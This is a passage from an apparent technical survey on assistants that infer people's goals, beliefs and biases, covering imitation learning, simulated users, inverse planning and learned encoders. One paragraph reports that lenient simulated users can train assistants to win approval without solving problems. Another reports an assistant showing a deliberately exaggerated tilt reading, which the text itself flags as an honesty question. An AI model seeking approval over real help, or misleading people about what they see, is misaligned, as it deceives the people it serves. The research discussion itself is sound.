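Selecting students by their behaviour has a different effect from selecting them by their state. Suppose the designer keeps every student who showed a warning sign and a quarter of the rest. In the original training mix, this raises the share of M from 10 to 19 per cent. But M is still as common as before among students with a sign, and among those without one, so a policy that acts straight after observing whether there is a sign should make the same decisions as before. The selection does distort a response model fitted to the selected data. In those data, the sign appears with probability 0.94 under M and 0.50 under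 K, so the designer would conclude that a sign multiplies the odds of M by 1.9 instead of 4.

### How imitation errors build up

One way to train an assistant is *behaviour cloning*, training a network to predict what a human helper did at each point in a set of records. The network learns from histories produced by the helper's actions, but when deployed it acts on histories produced by its own.

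Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the loss this can cause. Suppose the clone departs from the expert with probability ε on the expert's histories, an interaction has T steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Then the clone's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the clone can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and may then face unfamiliar situations and do badly for up to T more steps. For a lesson of 20 turns and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 4. Doubling the length of the lesson raises it to 16.

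Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data under the learner's own policy:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first policy on the records.
2. Let that policy act, and ask the expert what they would have done at each point it reaches.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
4. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

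In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions so that the data do not fill up with situations only a very poor policy would reach.

If a policy departs from the expert with probability ε on its own histories, its extra cost over T turns is at most uTε, where u is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can quickly repair a mistake, u is small and the limit grows in proportion to T. With u = 2 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.4 for a lesson of 20 turns and 0.8 for one of 40. When a mistake spoils the rest of the interaction, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning. The expert can easily repair a brief answer to a student with the misconception on the next turn, but can't easily repair a mistake that leads a lost student to close the program.

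Later work narrows the gap between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For n recorded interactions, a finite set Π of candidate policies and a total payoff between 0 and R, they limit the clone's regret against a deterministic expert to the order of

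R · log|Π| / n

The limit from the standard analysis has an additional factor of T. If the reward for each step can be as high as 1, then R = T, and the new limit grows with T instead of T². The new limit is lower because it is based on how often the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an interaction, instead of on a separate penalty for every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled so that length alone made no difference, regret did not grow with the length of the task.

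The result assumes that the clone uses the same parameters at every step and that Π contains the expert's policy. For experts who choose partly at random, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. The assumption about Π fails when the helper sees something the assistant cannot, because no policy that depends only on the history can reproduce the helper's choices on the first turn.

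### Helpers who know more than the assistant

The human tutors in the 1,000 records could see their students' faces and earlier homework, and they explained only to students in M. Suppose a clone is trained on other such records with the original mix, in which 10 per cent of students are in M. On the first turn, the clone has no evidence about the student, so it gives a full explanation with probability 0.1, matching the records. If it does, the explanation is part of the history on the next turn. Every student in the records who received an explanation had the misconception, so the clone best predicts the human tutor's next action by treating this student as having it too. Its implicit posterior for M therefore rises from 0.1 to 1 without any new evidence from the student.

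A clone that always picks the most probable action makes the opposite error. It answers everyone briefly, and in the records only students in K received brief answers, so the posterior for M falls from 0.1 to 0. The clone will then treat every later warning sign as a slip. In a school where 60 per cent of students hold the misconception, none of them would ever get an explanation.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this *self-delusion*. If the assistant took action a and the student then responded with u, the clone's posterior is

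P(z | a, u) ∝ ρ(z) · P_helper(a | z) · P(u | z, a)

The correct posterior leaves out the middle factor:

P(z | do(a), u) ∝ ρ(z) · P(u | z, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the assistant chose without knowing z, so the action itself is not evidence about z. The student's response to it is evidence about z.

The error can outweigh a lot of real evidence. In an example by Ortega and colleagues, an expert knows which of five options is best and picks it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best option succeeds with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. When a clone of the expert picks an option, it treats its own choice as evidence and multiplies the odds that the option is best, relative to any other, by 6. If the option then fails, the clone divides those odds by only 3, so it becomes more confident in an option each time that option fails.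 In two of three sample runs, the clone settled largely on a wrong option. When the researchers removed the false evidence, the clone ended up picking mostly the best option in all three runs.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested when this happens in a similar task by varying the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback. A small change in either could determine whether the clone eventually matched the expert or repeated its first choice indefinitely. In one setting, the clone still succeeded only one time in five, the rate expected by chance, after 2,000 steps. Cloning worked over a wider range when the expert made more mistakes, which the researchers attribute to a lower density ratio between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

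A longer memory can therefore make a clone worse. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated robots to run at a target speed. The expert knew this speed, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving the clone the last five time steps lowered its performance. The performance of a DAgger learner with the same memory did not drop sharply, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better than a DAgger learner without memory.

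### Remedies for self-delusion

The simplest remedy is to collect demonstrations from helpers who see only what the assistant will see. If human tutors teach through the same text window, their choices depend on the history and not separately on z, so the misleading factor is the same for every value of z and cancels. These tutors will teach less well than classroom tutors, but they have to ask questions when they are unsure, and the assistant can learn to do the same.

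If the helper does know more, the assistant can take its own actions during training while the helper says what they would have done. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. The assistant predicts the helper's action before taking its own, and the lower the probability it gave the helper's answer, the larger its penalty. The interaction then continues from the assistant's action. This teaches the assistant not to treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden state, but it requires a helper who knows that state and students willing to work with a tutor that is still being trained.

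The procedure resembles DAgger but is used for a different reason. In the setting DAgger was designed for, its advantage shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert. With a hidden state, the bias remains no matter how large the network is or how many records it learns from.

Swamy and colleagues prove that methods that learn from their own interactions can match the expert's average reward in the long run. This holds if the history eventually reveals what the expert knew, the learner can recover from early mistakes, and at least one of the policies it can choose from uses the history well enough. Some of these methods need only recorded demonstrations and interaction with the environment, without an expert to answer questions. The proof assumes that the hidden state stays fixed for the whole interaction. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable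 Confounding* (2025) extends the setting to hidden information that changes during the interaction.

Records of human tutoring are generally not enough on their own. If the assistant explains where the human tutor answered briefly, the rest of that record does not show what would have happened next. A record that begins with an explanation is not a good substitute, because that student probably had a different hidden state. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from records alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden state. One practical option is to have tutors write down their diagnosis. If the diagnoses are correct, the designer can estimate the response model and the tutors' policy separately, then combine them without the misleading factor.

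An assistant trained to imitate a helper who knows the person's hidden state will never set a diagnostic exercise, even if its imitation is perfectly corrected, because the helper never needs one. The assistant in effect samples a state from the posterior and does what the helper would do in that state. Where questions are valuable, the assistant needs demonstrations from less informed helpers or a reward for the results of its help. Learning from rewards usually takes many interactions, which is the main reason for simulating the people.

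### Generating varied partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) proposes GAMMA, a method for producing many different simulated partners. The paper tests it in Overcooked, a video game in which two players must coordinate to make soup in a shared kitchen.

GAMMA starts with recordings of pairs playing together. An encoder network compresses a player's recorded behaviour into a vector z of 16 numbers that can represent style, skill or strategy. A decoder network predicts the player's next action from z and what has happened so far. After training, the designer can draw a random z and use the decoder as a new partner. The assistant then learns by reinforcement learning, with a newly drawn partner in each episode. It never sees z, so it has to adapt to how the partner plays.

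The recordings can come from people or from artificial players, which can easily supply 100,000 games. To make the artificial partners more humanlike, Liang and colleagues encode a small set of human games and find the average z. They draw training partners from around that average and adjust the decoder to fit the human games. This is another form of oversampling that shifts the assistant's implicit prior towards partners who resemble the recorded people.

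They recruited 80 people online to play 60-second games with nine kinds of agent in two difficult kitchens. In one kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, players could make either onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. The table gives average team scores. "Directly" means the assistant trained with the artificial players themselves or, for human games, with a clone of the recorded people.

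| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, directly | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, directly | Multi-strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP (artificial players at different stages of training) | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi (artificial players with incompatible conventions) | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP (artificial players trained for variety) | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
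| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human games combined | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA significantly improved scores in six of the eight comparisons. The gain for MEP in Counter Circuit and the loss for human games in Multi-strategy Counter were not significant. The combined version had the highest scores in both kitchens, 20 and 9 per cent above the best method without GAMMA, but the 9 per cent difference was not significant either. The article's text gives improvements of 60 and 43 per cent over the strongest competitors, which do not match its table.

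In the onion-and-tomato kitchen, a simple clone of human players therefore did about as well as the most elaborate method, and better than all three artificial populations used directly. A small amount of human data can be more useful than a large artificial population that plays in ways people do not.

The CoMeDi scores in the same kitchen show that a varied population can still have a gap. Onion and tomato strategies can ruin each other's soup, and the CoMeDi algorithm avoids including players who could get the game stuck in this way. Its population never used tomatoes, so GAMMA, which can blend the strategies in its data, had no tomato strategy to blend. GAMMA's partners therefore did not use tomatoes either, and the assistant worked poorly with people who did.

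The participants also improved as they played more rounds, so a partner with a fixed z only approximates a person who is still learning the game.

### Language models as simulated users

Designers of conversational assistants increasingly use a language model as the simulated user. They commonly give the model a goal and tell it to play a person who has that goal. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters to real people. They trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user. Each simulated user had a goal taken from a real conversation. The judging models that set the reward had access to this goal, but the assistant did not.

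In a study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one in 51 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages to the untrained one in 58 per cent of comparisons, and to the role-play version in 57 per cent.

Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-play more realistic, and compared the results on a benchmark built from real conversations. With ordinary role-play, the trained assistant beat the untrained one in 55 per cent of cases. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's opening message raised this to 60 per cent, and adding personality descriptions such as impatience gave 61 per cent. The fine-tuned simulator gave 68 per cent. Real opening messages make the start of the conversation representative, but the simulated user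 still produces all the later turns, so the assistant can still be trained on unrepresentative histories.

Larger role-playing models did not clearly help, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the figure to 75 per cent. Fine-tuning had the greatest advantage on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and no significant advantage on mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too predictable, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

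A simulated user can also be too easy to please. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators may agree with the assistant's mistakes, so training can teach the assistant to win approval without solving the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that language models rate interactions more favourably than people do. GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18 per cent of the rating scale. This leniency matters more if the simulator also supplies the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for instance, trains simulated users both to write messages and to evaluate each of the assistant's replies.

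Varying the simulated users does not correct an error that they all share. A designer could create 10,000 simulated students with different knowledge, moods and working styles who all ask questions when they are confused. An assistant could learn to help all of them and still fail in a school where confused students keep quiet.

Testing an assistant with a simulator it did not train with can expose some of these errors. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also worked with the role-playing models. But if both simulators learned from people who ask questions when confused, this test will not show how the assistant treats a confused student who says nothing.

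## Inferring the state with an explicit model of how the person thinks

No collection of recorded or simulated people will contain every combination of goals, beliefs and habits that an assistant encounters. If the assistant has an explicit model of how people choose, it can calculate how someone with a combination missing from the collection would probably act. It can then use these predictions to infer a person's state from their actions.

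### From a choice rule to a posterior over goals

In an influential proposal for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from 2000, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the demonstrated behaviour had to beat every alternative by a margin under the inferred reward. That method picks a single reward and treats the person's behaviour as the clear winner. *Bayesian inverse planning* allows for mistakes and keeps a probability for every goal the person might have. It works as follows:

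1. For each possible goal, calculate how good each available action would be for someone with that goal.
2. Turn these values into action probabilities, using a rule for how people choose.
3. After each action the person takes, update the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule.

The usual choice rule is Boltzmann rationality:

P(u | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, u; g)) / Σ_u′ exp(β · Q(s, u′; g))

Here g is the goal, and Q(s, u; g) is the total payoff the person can expect after taking action u in world state s. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

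Suppose a student using the algebra tutor can either open a worked example or reveal the answer. A student who wants to learn the method values the example at 1 and the answer at 0, and a student who only wants to finish values them the other way round. With β = 1, each student picks the option they prefer with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If both goals are equally likely at the start, the probability that the student wants to learn rises to 0.73 after they open one example and to 0.88 after they open a second. With β = 3, it would rise to 0.95 after one example.

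Most real cases also need a planner for step 1, because an action's value depends on what it makes possible later. For example, someone who wants to go through a locked door may first walk away from it to fetch the key.

The list of goals can also change during the interaction. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. A large language model generates goals such as "open the oven" from a description of the scene, and adds new ones as the scene changes. The system computes how the robot would move towards each goal, and assumes that the probability of a joystick input grows exponentially with how well its direction matches that movement. In a study with 12 participants, people completed about as many tasks as with the joystick alone, in about the same time, but spent less of that time steering. Eleven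 of them preferred the new system to direct control and two other assistants. The objects had visual markers on them, so the study did not test whether the robot could recognise the objects without them.

### Beliefs, memory and biases as part of the unknown

People act on what they believe, which may differ from what is true. Someone who looks for a lost phone in an unlikely place probably wants the phone and misremembers where it was. To allow for this, the designer replaces the world state in the choice rule with the person's belief b̃ and adds parameters θ for traits such as memory or bias:

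P(u | b̃, g, θ) = exp(β · Q(b̃, u; g, θ)) / Σ_u′ exp(β · Q(b̃, u′; g, θ))

The assistant then updates the probability of each combination of goal, belief and trait. The model has separate parts for how memory fades, how the person forms beliefs from what they still remember, and how they choose. If each part correctly describes a cause of the behaviour, the model still applies when those causes combine in new ways.

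For example, suppose the training data contain forgetful students only on short exercises and students with good memories only on long ones. If the new school gives forgetful students long exercises, the ratio C in the regret bound is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the regret of a policy learned purely from the data. With an explicit model, the designer can estimate a forgetful student's θ on short exercises and use it to calculate what the student will remember on a long one. The prior must give the new combination a nonzero probability, but the designer can set that probability without having seen an example of the combination.

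A reward function is useful for the same reason. It may be much more compact than a policy, which has to specify what to do in every situation, because a planner can work out the actions from the reward. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can transfer to a new environment even if the data do not fully determine it. The proof requires training environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes (their transition matrices must be linearly independent).

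The accuracy of a prediction for a new state depends on the model's form. If a student forgets a detail with probability 0.1 at each step, they still remember it after three steps with probability 0.73 and after ten with probability 0.35. If forgetting instead slows down over time, so that the probability of remembering after n steps is (1 + n)^(−0.228), the probability is still 0.73 after three steps but 0.58 after ten. Data from three-step exercises cannot distinguish these models, so the designer needs evidence from at least one other interval or from research on memory.

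### Tracking a fading memory

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, infer how forgetful someone is and what they currently remember. They test their method on a T-maze, a classic working-memory task. A simulated person starts in a hallway. A room at the bottom of the hallway contains an object, and the top branches towards two ends. The person gets a reward only for reaching the end that shows the same object, and the reward is larger if they get there faster. They see only the squares around them, so they need to look at the object and remember it until the turn.

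The model of the person has three parts:

- **Memory.** At every step, each stored sighting of the object has probability θ of disappearing. This decay rate is fixed for each person.
- **Belief.** The person applies Bayes' rule correctly to whatever remains in memory. When a sighting disappears, the remembered past changes, so the person has to recompute the belief from the whole memory instead of updating the previous belief.
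- **Action.** The person follows the Boltzmann rule, using values that take both the belief and the decay rate into account. A forgetful person therefore plans around their forgetfulness.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for eleven memory decay rates from 0 to 1. With perfect memory, the simulated person glanced at the object and went straight to the correct end. At a decay rate of 0.4, they looked for longer before leaving. At 0.7, they sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check, and at 1 they guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see going back as a pointless detour.

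The assistant sees the person's surroundings and actions, but not their memory or decay rate. Calculating the exact posterior would mean summing over every possible corrupted memory, and the number of these grows rapidly with time. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a *particle filter*, which represents a probability distribution by a set of weighted guesses. Theirs is *nested*, so each guess about the decay rate has its own set of guesses about the person's memory. At each step, the filter

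1. lets every guessed memory fade at random, at the decay rate it belongs to;
2. works out what someone with that memory would believe, and how probable the observed action would then be;
3. multiplies the weight of each guessed memory by that probability;
4. multiplies the weight of each decay rate by the average probability across its memories, then rescales all the weights.

One action can be evidence about both the decay rate and whether the person remembers the object. Suppose the decay rate is either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability, and the person saw the object only once, so that memory has had three chances to fade. Of 1,000 guessed memories for each rate, about 729 still contain the object at a rate of 0.1, and about 27 at a rate of 0.7. The person then turns back towards the room, which someone who remembers the object would do with probability 0.05 and someone who has forgotten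 it with probability 0.8. The average probability of turning back is therefore 0.25 at the lower rate and 0.78 at the higher one. After the person turns back, the probability of the higher rate rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the probability that the person has forgotten the object rises from 0.62 to 0.96.

After 100 steps in the T-maze, the filter's estimate of the decay rate was within 0.009 of the true value on average. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze, and the error had fallen by 90 per cent by step 45. Some decay rates were harder to tell apart than others. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, 0.6 also remained plausible for a while, because people with either rate often act alike. When the simulated people behaved very randomly, the estimates improved more slowly and ended up less accurate.

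Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of something they had seen, or suggest an action, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. It rarely intervened for people with decay rates up to 0.3. Between 0.4 and 0.8 it gave far more reminders and suggestions, and at 0.9 and above it relied more on suggestions. This makes sense because a reminder only helps if the person still remembers it when they need it. If they have two chances to forget it before the turn, they will still remember it with probability 0.81 at a decay rate of 0.1, but only 0.01 at a rate of 0.9.

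These results show that the inference works when the model is right. Every person in the tests was simulated. Their memory followed exactly the process built into the filter, and their true decay rate was one of the filter's eleven candidate values. The simulated people and the filter also both had correct information about how the maze worked. The people believed every reminder and accepted a suggested action whenever they were unsure enough. Zhu and colleagues report which help the assistant chose and when, but not how much better people did with it. They acknowledge that their model of memory is probably too simple for real people.

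### Correcting mistaken beliefs about controls and surroundings

Two earlier projects tested explicit models on human players. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) model people who misjudge what the controls will do. Such a person may choose actions that would work well if the controls behaved as they expect, but that work badly in reality. Standard IRL assumes that people know the real dynamics and infers the reward. Reddy and colleagues instead use training tasks with known rewards to infer the dynamics that the person has in mind.

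One training task is usually not enough to infer what the person believes about the controls. If the person always tries to reach the same place, their actions fit a belief that every button leads there. Having them pursue several known goals rules out such explanations, because the same beliefs have to explain all the behaviour. In simulations, estimates of these beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. Another solution is to assume that the person's beliefs are close to how the controls actually work.

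In a study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Fitting up to seven settings of the game's physics to the way they played showed that they played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then used the fitted settings to calculate where the player expected each command to move the craft. It took the action that would bring the craft closest to there under the game's actual physics, so it didn't need to know the landing site.

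Players with the assistant landed successfully more often and crashed less. The craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and players went from 18 to 84 actions a minute, which helped them keep it stable. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. These results suggest that the model is useful, but nobody could check it against what players believed. Players may have understood the physics but been unable to plan or react quickly enough, which could look like believing the game was slower than it was.

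In *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020), the assistant changes what the person sees and leaves the actions to them. It estimates the true state of the world, predicts what the person would believe after each possible display, and shows the display that should bring their belief closest to its own estimate. It uses the person's earlier attempts at the task to learn how they form beliefs. After each attempt, it asks what the person was trying to do, then looks for a way of forming beliefs that would make their actions sensible.

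Twelve people each tried four tasks, two with a bias that the researchers knew and two where the assistant had to learn it:

- **Recognising handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time.** The assistant chose which rows to reveal first, and accuracy was 74.2 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent when the rows appeared in random order.
- **Driving with a delayed video feed.** The assistant showed a prediction of the present view during delays, and people stayed on the road significantly better.
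- **Finding the way from descriptions of nearby objects.** The researchers left some objects off the players' map. The assistant learned that players ignored descriptions of these objects, stopped mentioning them, and got players to their goal faster.
- **Keeping a lunar lander level.** The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator by an amount that varied from player to player, and players kept the craft more level.

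The researchers did not measure beliefs, so the displays may have helped for some other reason. They also ran a test with simulated blind users, whose beliefs they could read directly. The average log-probability of the true position rose from −1.70 to −0.72, which corresponds to a rise in typical probability from about 0.18 to about 0.49.

The exaggerated indicator also raises a question of honesty, because it shows a false reading. The method assumes that people keep forming beliefs in the same way after the assistance begins. A player who learned to judge tilt correctly would overcorrect until the assistant updated its model. However, Reddy and colleagues say that adaptation tended to help in practice.

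### Advising people with unknown biases

De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, model how someone with unknown goals and biases responds to advice by applying the Boltzmann rule twice. The person first chooses the best action they can think of, with some randomness. They then compare it with the adviser's suggestion and switch with probability

exp(β₂ · G) / (1 + exp(β₂ · G))

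where G is how much better the suggestion seems to them than their own choice, and β₂ is how consistently they make this comparison. A rejected suggestion is therefore evidence about the person's goals and biases, and the adviser plans its suggestions partly for what the response will reveal.

In one test, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An adviser that didn't allow for this could mistake the bias for a dislike of distant museums. Over 75 runs, the tested adviser's plans were significantly better than those of every comparison method once the person had made at least 18 choices. Versions that assumed everyone or no one had the bias were significantly worse after 11 choices.

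In another test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. The adviser raised their average total reward from 123.7 to 185.5. An automated system that knew the true reward scored 187.6, and the best automated system that had to infer the reward from the manager's behaviour scored 165.6. Again, versions that assumed a particular bias, or none, did worse.

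A person can reject a bad suggestion, whereas a mistaken automated action takes effect immediately. This protection is weaker if a bias makes people accept bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model of the person has the wrong form, and say that a perfect model of human behaviour is unlikely.

### People who are still learning what they want

Someone who tries different film genres before settling on thrillers does not know their own tastes at first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing how rewarding those actions were. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

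Suppose we know only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can guess that the person's latest choice is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the total loss from the person's own choices. When the best option depends on the world state, the observer guesses the person's latest choice in that state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

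But the observer can't learn how much the person values the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or like all genres equally, and would have no regret either way. An assistant could safely recommend another thriller, but if none were available, it would have no basis for choosing something else.

An observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann rule and their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. The difference in reward between options u₁ and u₂ is then approximately

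(1/β) · log [N(u₁) / N(u₂)]

where N counts how often the person has chosen each option. Early mistakes have less influence as the counts grow. Take a student with β = 1 who tries two study methods equally often for 20 choices, then picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The true difference in reward is 2.20. The observer's estimate is about 1.52 after 100 choices and 2.11 after 1,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough, but their upper bound on the error is loose when the person rarely chooses some option. The observer must also know β. The work contains no experiments. The researchers note that the Boltzmann rule ignores the limits of human reasoning, because following it exactly requires perfect estimates of every option's value.

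### When the choice rule is wrong

The main objection to explicit models is that people do not choose by any of these rules, and a wrong rule can mislead an assistant as badly as the reversed warning signs did. Suppose a student wants to learn but reveals the answer 60 per cent of the time out of habit. Under the rule with β = 1, each revealed answer multiplies by e (about 2.7) the odds that the student only wants to finish, and each opened example divides those odds by e. After 50 choices, the student will typically have revealed 30 answers and opened 20 examples, which makes the odds about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal.

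A wrong β does less harm here. If the true value is 1 and the designer assumes 3, the assistant becomes confident too soon. If it acts once a goal reaches a probability of 0.9, it will act after the first choice and be wrong for 27 per cent of students. After seeing more choices, though, it will usually reach the right conclusion.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact results for an observer who knows a person's full policy. If the inferred reward has to rank all possible policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. If the inferred reward only has to lead to the same optimal policies, the person's mistakes can also follow other patterns, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The habitual student doesn't meet this condition because their most frequent action is revealing the answer. *Partial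 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind for all three standard choice rules.

These rules are optimal choice, the Boltzmann rule and *causal entropy maximisation*, which Reddy and colleagues used for the lunar lander. Under causal entropy maximisation, people also value having many options later. Given a choice between one activity worth 1 and a menu of five activities worth 0.5 each, someone who follows this rule with β = 1 picks the menu 75 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule would conclude that the menu contains something worth more than 1, and an assistant acting on that conclusion would steer the person away from the better activity.

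*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a very mild mismatch between the model and the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a serious concern for any assistant that will use the reward in new situations. But an assistant that only has to choose between a brief answer and a full explanation may choose correctly even with a poor estimate of the reward.

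### Detecting and limiting the damage

A posterior gives the probability of each available explanation relative to the others, but doesn't show whether any of them fits. A designer can check the fit by comparing predicted and actual behaviour. Over 200 choices, the habitual student will open about 80 examples, while a student who only wanted to finish would open about 54, with a standard deviation of 6. The mismatch is clear, but the cause is still unclear because lowering β to 0.4 would make the wrong goal, only wanting to finish, fit almost perfectly.

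Behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so even a designer who learns biases from data, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, needs further assumptions or another source of information. Reddy and colleagues avoid part of the problem by learning people's mistakes on tasks where the researchers already know the goal. In their simulations with mistaken users, this led to accurate estimates of rewards on a new task, while standard IRL failed. A method that estimated rewards and mistaken beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Similarly, the tutor could ask some students to learn the method, then record how often they reveal the answer anyway. This helps only if students have the same habit when they choose their own goals.

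The designer can also include several possible biases and let the assistant infer which one applies, as De Peuter and Kaski do. Their comparisons show that this can work better than assuming the wrong bias. A correctly modelled bias can even help the observer, as with the optimist in *Human irrationality*. The list still has to include something close to the real bias, and a longer list may leave more explanations that fit, as Lang and Forré's results on broader models imply.

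When the model may be wrong, the assistant can limit how much it relies on its conclusions. Fu and colleagues never let the probability of a goal exceed 0.95. In the student example, with such a cap, it would take three opened examples rather than ten to bring the odds back to about even after the 50 choices. Their robot helps only when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and its movement makes up only a tenth of the combined command, so the person can override it. If the person's input points away from the movements for every proposed goal, the robot stops helping and asks the language model for new goals. This safeguard works when none of the goals fit, but it would not protect the habitual student, whose behaviour fits the wrong goal fairly well.

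## Learning to infer the state from interaction histories

An explicit model of a person can only represent the goals, habits and mistakes that its designer thought of. The alternative is to train a neural network to find the differences between people in records of interaction. An *encoder* E turns the interaction history h into a short list of numbers called a *code*, e = E(h). The policy π then chooses an action from the world state s and the code, a = π(s, e). GAMMA uses a similar code to generate training partners, but here the assistant computes the code during use to work out whom it is helping.

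Any policy with memory has to do something similar internally, using the training mix as its implicit prior. A separate encoder lets the designer choose what the code should predict, and that choice affects which differences between people the code preserves.

### What each training signal preserves

If an encoder learns only to predict some quantity, it has no reason to distinguish two histories that lead to the same prediction. The usual signals therefore preserve different things:

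| The encoder learns to predict | Differences it preserves | Differences it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The person's next action | Those that affect what the person does next, including habits that don't affect which help is best | Those that the current situation does not bring out |
| The next observation | Those with a visible effect, along with changes in the surroundings that have nothing to do with the person | Those with no visible effect yet |
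| The reward | Those that affect how well the assistant's actions work | Different behaviour with the same payoff |
| A known type label | Those between labels | Those between people with the same label |

For example, students in M1 and M2 give the same answers to subtraction exercises, so an encoder trained to predict answers to those exercises will give both kinds of student the same code. An encoder trained to predict rewards will give them different codes if the tutor tries both explanations and the student's later behaviour reveals which kind the student is. But once it is clear that a student knows the procedure, this encoder can leave out whether the student is careful or hasty, which the tutor needs to know to interpret later slips.

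Predicting only the next action can lose important information. Suppose again that the warning sign appears with probability 0.1 for careful students who know the procedure, 0.6 for hasty students who know it, and 0.8 for students with the misconception. One student is hasty and knows the procedure. Another works slowly and has the misconception with probability 0.71; otherwise, she is careful and knows the procedure. Both will show the warning sign next with probability of about 0.6, but the hasty student needs a brief answer and the slow one probably needs an explanation. Predicting the next two answers distinguishes them, because the probability of two warning signs in a row is 0.36 for the hasty student and 0.46 for the slow one.

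The designer can also train the encoder using only the policy's reward, so that it learns whatever improves the help. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, compared this approach with two of the other signals. In their grid world, a simulated walker heads for one of four goals, and a helper can open a shortcut through a wall for a penalty. Before deciding, the helper sees the first four steps of four earlier walks by the same walker in other layouts. The table shows average returns, where values closer to zero are better.

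| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| Sees no earlier walks | −4.82 |
| Learns the code from its own reward only | −4.66 |
| First learns to predict the walker's actions | −4.59 |
| First learns to predict the walker's goal from labels | −4.59 |
| Is told the goal | −4.48 |

Learning from reward alone achieved about half of the improvement that knowing the goal would have brought, and predicting actions achieved about two thirds. Adding labels gave no further improvement, probably because the walkers took the shortest route, so their steps revealed their goals. The same four types of walker appeared in training and testing, so the experiment shows how well the helper recognises familiar types in new layouts.

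Labels may matter more when the assistant has to recognise an intention quickly. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant that adjusts a racing driver's steering and speed. The simulated drivers had labelled intentions, to overtake an opponent or stay behind, or to keep to the opponent's left or right. If the assistant misjudges the intention, its adjustments work against the driver's.

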